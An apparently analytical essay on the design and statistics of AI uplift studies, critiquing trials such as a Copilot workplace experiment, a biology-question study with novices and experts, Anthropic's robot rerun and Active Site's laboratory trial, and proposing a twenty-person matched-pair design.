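The assigned method required pairs to meet, talk first and leave the first draft to Copilot, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these and any other changes. Many pairs also had trouble connecting. Among those that handed in a plan and answered questions about how they had worked, pairs that followed the method averaged 12.5 points and pairs that never managed to meet averaged 12.3. This makes it doubtful that joint drafting caused the lower scores, but the evidence is weak because pairs were not randomly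 assigned to these two groups.

The sessions also took place at different times of day. Everyone with a free choice worked in the morning, and everyone with the set method worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, argue that tiredness cannot explain a gap of 0.81 standard deviations, since research on the body clock finds drops of at most about 0.3. This is a good argument against tiredness, but as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a slow network or a worn-out instructor. Because each condition had only one session, the trial cannot separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the session, and a trial with one team per condition has the same weakness.

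Two other problems affect the size of the gap more than its direction. About 27% of pairs with the set method handed in nothing, compared with 4% of the others. Under extreme assumptions about which pairs these were, the loss ranges from 3.3 to 7.0 points. The second problem is that an AI model graded the plans and gave longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the loss from 5.0 points to 3.3, although writing less may be an effect of the method.

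Before a second task, the afternoon employees had training that encouraged them to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the morning employees had ordinary training in Copilot's features. Each person then wrote a document alone. The average scores, 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, did not differ significantly, and 68% of all documents had full marks. Everyone with the new training had just used the set method, so any effect of the training is mixed with carry-over from the first task. Randomizing the method and the training separately would have produced a two-by-two design, and running all four groups in both sessions would have controlled for time of day.

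### Novices, experts and models on biology questions

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities published a study with most of the useful comparison groups. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

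However, that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which is only about 3.4 times as high. If the controls' 5% is exact, the interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27% with models. If the controls had scored 40%, the same odds ratio would have meant 73% with models, less than twice the controls' accuracy.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of an AI model, objects that the multiplier sounds less impressive once readers see the base rates, because 17% is still a low level of competence. This is a fair criticism of the multiplier, but a score of 17% does not necessarily show low competence, because many questions required people to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Experts scored only 22% on one set of questions about practical virology.

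The post also argues that only one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, involved knowledge with a plausible harmful use. That seems too strict, because two other sets tested practical knowledge of viruses and human pathogens. Still, the long exercise was the only set where models did not help. Novices scored 53% with them and 58% without, probably because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start and had little left to search for.

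Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on human pathogens and 28% against 22% on practical virology, but 25% against 33% on molecular biology. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could take an hour and a half. Extra time alone does not explain the novices' scores, since novices without models had it too and scored 10% on pathogens and 5% on virology. But experts might have used another hour better than novices did. The result shows that novices with models and plenty of time can outscore experts who have no AI and much less time.

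Models alone often did better than novices who used them, scoring 49% to the novices' 25% on molecular biology and 61% to 42% on a set of questions about practical research skills. The novices could have copied the answers, but 83% of those with models reported checking them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because researchers can identify the strongest model after marking the answers, while a novice has to choose one beforehand.

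The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 28%, the best model alone 21% and the average model 11%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early. People also had up to four hours per question, while the models answered a single prompt. The novices' advantage may have come from their own contribution, the extra time or the questions being online.

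In the long virology exercise, two of the four models working alone refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero, which lowered the models' average. The instructions for people also mistakenly left out a requirement in the last part, so the graders marked people on seven criteria there and models on ten. The models' average therefore reflects their willingness to answer and a different marking scheme as well as their ability.

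### Project Fetch without the people

Before the first Project Fetch experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the robot tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. That check serves as a rough model-alone group. The team that used Claude got much further than the model had alone, so the people on it contributed something essential.

In Anthropic's June 2026 rerun, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone and took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

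| | Model alone | Model with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Failed to connect to the robot | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | Not tested |

The empty cell matters because two things changed when the time fell from 181 minutes to under 10: the model was newer, and no people took part. The rerun shows that people were no longer necessary for these tasks. It does not measure how much Opus 4.7 would help a team, or whether a team would have slowed it down.

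The comparison is uneven. Opus 4.7's time is an average over three runs, which differed little, while each team had one attempt. A researcher also plugged the laptop into the robot for the model, which may have solved part of the connection problem. The researcher then entered the prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move on.

Anthropic left out the tasks that needed human hands. Claude did not have to drive the robot with the manufacturer's controller, and the times exclude the stage in which someone used Claude's program to steer the robot to the ball. People were likely to do relatively well on these tasks, so the total time favours the model as a measure of the whole project.

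None of this could plausibly close so large a gap. A team three times as fast as the one with Claude would still have needed an hour.

Opus 4.7 failed at the final step, as both teams had. It could get the robot behind the ball but could not push the ball back under control. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers did write a program that fetched the ball, but Anthropic does not say how long this took or whether the researcher used Claude. This shows that the step was possible, but not that people are better at it than the model, since the volunteers also failed. A fair comparison would give several experts the same time limit as the model and give the model as many attempts as the experts.

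### What transcripts and logs can attribute

A transcript records what a participant asked, what the model answered and what she did next. Combined with a log of her work, it can show that a correct step appeared in the model's answer before it appeared in her notes, or that she copied a mistake. Transcripts can also identify participants who never used the model for the part of the task they succeeded at.

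A log cannot show what a participant would have done without the model. Suppose all 50 people in an AI group took a crucial step from the model's answer, while 30 of 50 control participants found the same step online. In the logs, every success in the AI group would appear to come from the model, but the uplift at that step is 40 percentage points, because 60% of the control group succeeded without it. Logs can also understate the model's contribution. An explanation from the model on Monday may lead a participant to an idea on Tuesday that looks entirely like their own.

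Notes written after the task are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues used AI models to label participants' written comments, and estimated that access to models raised the share of responses describing the correction of a major error by 37 percentage points. They suggest that error correction may explain much of the benefit. But only 17% of participants with models, and 10% of those without, mentioned correcting a major error, so the 37-point estimate is hard to take literally. Participants with models also wrote longer comments, which gave them more room to mention corrections.

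In the same study, 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, a result that is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the safeguards were weak or, as *Novice Uplift?* argues, that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger them.

Redoing some of the logged tasks under another condition supplies the missing comparison. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing them at random, with known probabilities. Let T be the score with a person and AI together, m a prediction of what the AI would score alone, and q the chance of rerunning the task with the AI alone. If the rerun happens and gives a score of Y, the estimated gain from having the person involved is

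T − m − (Y − m)/q.

Without a rerun, the estimate is T − m. Suppose T is 70, the predicted score m is 60, the chance of a rerun q is one in five, and the AI would really score 64. The estimate is −10 if the researchers rerun the task and 10 if they do not. On average it is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6, which is the true gain of 70 − 64. A bad prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In their scheme, tasks with less predictable results are more likely to be rerun, and a task that costs four times as much is half as likely to be rerun.

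Rerunning a task with the model alone usually takes little effort, but repeating it without AI requires a person of similar skill who has not seen the task before, which amounts to adding another control group.

To measure what the model contributes at a particular step, researchers can also remove access to it for a randomly chosen group of the participants who reach that step. If 80% of those who keep access complete the step and 50% of those who lose it do, access at that step raises the completion rate by 30 percentage points for people who have used the model until then. It may help people who have worked alone from the start more, because those who have used the model may already have the answer in their notes.

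## Planning a trial that handles these problems together

Remedies for these problems can conflict. For example, using separate rooms stops answers from spreading but adds another confound. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the most useful published example of a design that addressed most of these problems at once. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also published enough detail to show where the design fell short.

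### How Active Site set up its trial

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people worked on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

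People were eligible only if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half of the participants were nevertheless studying biological sciences. On a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, the control group averaged 4.4 and the AI group 5.0, so neither group contained many people who already knew the work.

Before randomisation, everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. One passage of the paper lists this training as part of the AI group's treatment, but the control group had it too. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the models add for people who have taken the course, and does not include the benefit of the course.

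An independent statistician assigned people at random, using public random numbers that nobody could predict or alter. The statistician randomized the morning and afternoon sessions separately so that each had enough space for both groups, which worked in separate rooms. Despite the firewalls, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted occasional AI use in the exit survey, while 75 of the 77 people in the AI group used the models. If everyone in the control group who used AI admitted it, the gap in use was about 92 percentage points, and dilution would have shrunk any measured effect by only about 8%.

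To keep the scoring blind, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over. The scorers measured each sample against a numerical standard. Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, with everyone counted in the group they were assigned to and dropouts counted as failures. They later replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had succeeded, and cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour the AI. Lowering the virus threshold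 still changed what the trial was estimating, because it made success easier for everybody.

### What the trial found

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 |
| Producing virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 |
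| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 |

The main result comes from five successes in the control group and four in the AI group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the increase of about 22 points that Active Site designed the trial to detect. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could still have more than doubled a very small success rate. Anyone who calls this result "no uplift" should say whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

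The p-value of 0.059 for growing cells comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test gives about 0.10. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better (80% versus 63%, one-sided p = 0.025). That comparison excludes people based on what they did after assignment, so it is less trustworthy than the one that includes everyone.

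Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. The model used partial pooling, which treats the effects on different tasks as related but not identical and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for tasks with little data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the true ratio is above 1 was 85.5%.

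For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the model also used results from tasks on which the AI group did better. That is reasonable if how much AI helps with growing cells predicts how much it helps with assembling DNA, but five tasks are too few to show how much the effects vary between tasks. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is better used as a starting estimate for the next trial than as a test of whether the AI models helped.

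The results for partial progress were more favourable to the AI group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead on many steps at once, which makes chance a more plausible explanation than it would be for 22 independent results. The count also depends on how researchers define the steps. On the virus task, the AI group was ahead at every step in the detailed list, but ten people in each group reached the stricter, preregistered milestone.

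### What good design did not fix

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Active Site expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. These estimates came from pilot simulations, whose predictions for the control group were close for growing cells (53% predicted, 55% actual) but far too high for assembling DNA (58.5%, against 18%) and producing virus (42%, against 12%).

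Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. They would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the one-sided test they first planned.

Outside forecasts would have given some warning. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column below shows the power the trial would have had if each prediction had been right, again for the one-sided test in the original plan.

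| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 91% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 45% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

The trial had its intended statistical power only under Active Site's own figures. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was almost over, so the forecasts could not influence the trial's size. A team that collects such forecasts before recruiting can enlarge the trial, make the task easier or choose another main outcome.

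The forecasters were more wrong about the AI group than about the control group. Allowing for chance, the control group's true success rate plausibly lies between 3% and 15%, which includes the median forecast of 12%. The range for the AI group is 2% to 13%, which excludes both the overall median forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but Parry and colleagues warn that differences between such small groups of forecasters are noisy.

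A researcher who helped lead the trial calls predictions registered in advance a very useful reference point in a post for METR. Without them, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected the result. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and nine raised it. The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed.

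That figure may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Newer models gave more accurate answers. Hands-on skills that text cannot teach therefore don't fully explain the absence of clear uplift in 2025, which contrasts with the large gains Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks. Finding out how many more people would have succeeded with better advice would take another trial.

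Participants also chose which task to work on and when, and they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce virus. The comparison between the two groups on the virus task is still fair under those rules, but some of the AI group's lead may exist only because more of its members got that far. Among people who had grown cells, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the control group went on to produce enough virus. This smaller gap is also confounded, because AI affected who reached that stage. To measure how much AI helped with the virus task alone, the team would have had to give everyone healthy cells.

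The treatment also changed when the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The groups remained comparable, but the result applies to a selection of models that changed over the summer rather than to any one model. Freezing the list would have given a more clearly defined estimand, but it would have meant testing models that were already out of date.

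A less obvious weakness is that the trial measured participants' backgrounds too late. Participants filled in the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after they had started work in their groups, and took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end of the study. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that test had about 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, whereas previous laboratory experience made almost no difference. Active Site had already excluded people with much experience, so the remaining participants varied little in it. If the team had given the reasoning test before randomisation, it could have used the scores to balance the groups.

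### A plan for twenty people

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year, according to the same researcher's post for METR. Many teams will have only a few weeks and about twenty participants. Suppose such a team wants to know whether a model helps beginners with a harmless ten-step laboratory exercise that takes a day.

The team first writes down its estimand, which is the average difference in how many steps adults with no laboratory experience complete in one six-hour session when they have the internet and one named version of a model, rather than the internet alone. Everyone counts in the group they were assigned to, and people who leave early keep the steps they completed. Before anyone starts, the team publicly posts this definition with a date, along with the scoring rules and the planned analysis.

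All twenty people then take the same short course in using the model, followed by a pre-test with a reasoning test and a brief practical exercise. They also report how much they use AI, and agree to accept either condition before they learn which one they will have. The team ranks people by a combined score, using a formula it fixed in advance, and pairs neighbours in the ranking. Someone outside the team then tosses a coin to assign the conditions within each pair.

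Both members of a pair work at the same time in separate rooms. A second coin toss decides who gets which room, so that neither condition always gets the better one. The study computers block other AI tools, and afterwards everyone is asked what they used, with no penalty for any answer.

Each person gets one try of up to 30 minutes at each step. Anyone who fails receives a correctly prepared sample and moves on, so all twenty people attempt all ten steps. Staff otherwise help only for safety, and they log when they stepped in, whom they helped and what they said. If an unplanned hint helps one control participant complete three more steps, the measured uplift falls by only 0.3 steps. The team can use the log to report the result with and without the steps gained from hints. The person scoring the samples doesn't know which participants had the model.

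### The randomisation test

A randomisation test calculates how often the coin tosses alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed. Suppose that in the ten pairs the AI user completes 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 more steps than their partner, an average of 2.1. If the model made no difference to anyone, each person would have completed the same number of steps with or without it, so a different coin toss would only have changed the sign of that pair's difference.

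Ten coin tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. The average is at least 2.1 steps in either direction in 30 of them, so the p-value is 30/1,024, or 0.029. The calculation relies only on the coin tosses and on participants not affecting one another, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve and the participants don't have to resemble people in general.

### The smallest effect the plan can detect

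Before recruiting, the team should work out the smallest true effect that it would have an 80% chance of detecting. For matched pairs, this is approximately

(2.26 + 0.88) × s × √(2(1 − ρ)) / √10

where s is the standard deviation of scores within a group, ρ is the correlation between partners' scores, and 10 is the number of pairs. The number 2.26 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.88 from the 80% chance of detection. Both apply to ten pairs. If s is 2.5 steps and ρ is 0.3, the smallest detectable effect is 2.9 steps out of ten.

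| Design with twenty people | 5% threshold | 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups without pairs | 3.3 steps | 4.6 steps |
| Pairs with a correlation of 0.3 | 2.9 steps | 4.4 steps |
| Pairs with a correlation of 0.6 | 2.2 steps | 3.3 steps |

Counting steps lets a trial of this size detect a much smaller effect. If the team recorded only whether each person completed the whole exercise, and 20% did so without AI, about 88% would have to do so with AI for two groups of ten to give the same 80% chance of a significant result. However, a model may help people with the early steps but not help them complete the exercise, so the team should also report how many people finished every step without a replacement sample.

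The planned trial can therefore detect a large improvement in beginners' performance, but it will usually miss a small one. If the true effect is one step, the trial has only about a 16% chance of a significant result. If the result is significant, the estimate will typically be more than twice the true effect, because smaller estimates rarely reach significance. A reader who sees only the significant trials would greatly overestimate the model's effect.

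### The dispute over testing in small studies

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos that seeking statistical power or formal tests "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend instead recording in detail what people do at each stage, including the number and type of their mistakes. They also think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

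Description can reveal things a test would miss, such as the imaginary red button at Los Alamos. Hong and colleagues' records also helped explain their result. They show that AI users submitted their first request for DNA materials sooner than control participants did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

The argument from variation is weaker. If people differ greatly, two groups of five will often differ by chance, and a randomisation test shows how often. Leaving out the test doesn't remove that uncertainty. Romero-Severson and colleagues still call their results consistent with uplift, and readers who see three successes against one will draw their own conclusion. Many descriptive claims also need a comparison. To say that AI changes how beginners respond to mistakes, a researcher has to know how they respond without it.

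Their rule for sample size has a similar problem. They suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs 100 people, which is meant to let the study detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up need not match the chance of success. And if something happens to 1% of people, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance.

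They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because otherwise there is no room for improvement. The risk is that such tasks may be too hard even with AI. The core sequence in Active Site's trial was hard enough for the control group, but it was just as hard for the AI group, and the main comparison rested on nine successes. Hard tasks work best when researchers can also measure partial progress.

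*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, takes nearly the opposite position. It asks researchers to register their plans, calculate power in advance and require p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Without better information, they are to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A trial with two equal groups and 80% power would need about 330 to 590 people to meet these standards. Active Site's trial had fewer than half the lower number, and the median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110.

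The stricter threshold would reduce false positives from 5% to 0.5% of tests in which the model has no effect. That is sensible for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain. In a study of dangerous uses, however, missing real uplift may be the more harmful mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely. With ten pairs, a randomisation test can reach p < 0.005 only if the AI user wins in every pair, except perhaps the one with the smallest difference. A safety team would do better to report the whole interval and state the largest uplift that its data leave plausible.

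Pre-registration is easier to defend than a minimum sample size, because it requires little of a small team and prevents it from choosing among dozens of analyses after seeing the results. The two sides' positions also overlap more than they first appear to. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, all else being equal, and they call for large-scale experiments, possibly run by a consortium. Under the guidelines, researchers should collect interviews, chat logs and screen recordings as well as numerical data. A study of ten or twenty people can register its plan, describe what happened in detail and report an interval, as long as it doesn't present a non-significant result as evidence that the model is harmless.

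### Pooling several small trials

Small teams could also combine their results. In the twenty-person plan, the standard error of the uplift is about 0.94 steps. Averaging five such trials would reduce it to 0.42 steps and lower the smallest detectable effect from 2.9 steps to about 1.2.

This assumes that the model has the same effect in all five trials. The true effect might instead vary between trials because the teams use different tasks or recruit different people. If it varies with a standard deviation of one step, the standard error of the average is 0.61, and no number of participants per trial could reduce it below 0.45. Adding a sixth trial would help more than enlarging the first five.

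Partial pooling can also improve the estimate for a single trial. If one team measures an uplift of 3 steps and the average across many similar trials is 1 step, the pooled estimate for that team's setting is about 2.1 steps. This is slightly more than half of the way from the average to the team's measurement, because the variation between trials is slightly larger than the error within one.

Pooling trials reduces chance error but doesn't correct mistakes the trials share. If staff in all five trials gave the control group extra help, the pooled estimate would be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow. If only teams with impressive results published them, the estimate would be too high. The teams therefore need to agree in advance on the task, model version, control condition, attempt rule and scoring, and to publish every trial they register. Combining the Los Alamos pilot with Active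 Site's trial would meet none of these conditions, and it would be hard to say what the pooled estimate measured.

### The 33 guidelines

The guidelines are the most complete checklist available for this kind of trial, and they give practical advice on most of the confounds. Active Site's trial followed many of the guidelines but fell short on the timing of its baseline surveys, on balancing the groups by skill and on the significance threshold.

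Thirty-three requirements are a lot for a team of three or four people, and the list does not rank them. Recording AI use in the control group matters more than writing a plain-language summary, because failing to record it can ruin the comparison. The guidelines also recommend reporting results with and without adjustment for the time participants spent, but AI can change how long people work, so the adjusted figure may leave out part of the model's effect. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and small teams may struggle with the cost.

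### What a report must disclose

A shorter list is enough for readers to judge the confounds.

| What to disclose | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Pre-test scores and experience in each group, and when the team measured them | Whether chance gave one group more skill |
| Previous AI use, training, and how many people refused to take part | Whether the sample lacks heavy AI users, or controls depend on AI |
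| Time and tries allowed, with first-try and total successes | How far the control group caught up |
| AI use in both groups, and how the team detected it | How much the measured effect was diluted |
| Rooms, teams, supervisors and the log of help | Whether people affected one another's results |
| Model versions, dates and refusals | What treatment the AI group received |
| Raw counts for everyone assigned, including dropouts | Whether exclusions changed the result |
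| The registered plan and every later change | Whether the team chose its analysis after seeing the data |
| The interval and the smallest detectable effect | Which effects the study could have missed |

Published reports often leave out basic information about how a study was run. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is hard to tell from developers' model documentation what participants in an uplift study did: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous task secret, but they can publish session lengths, the number of tries, pre-test scores and the number of control participants who used AI without revealing how to carry out any step of the task.
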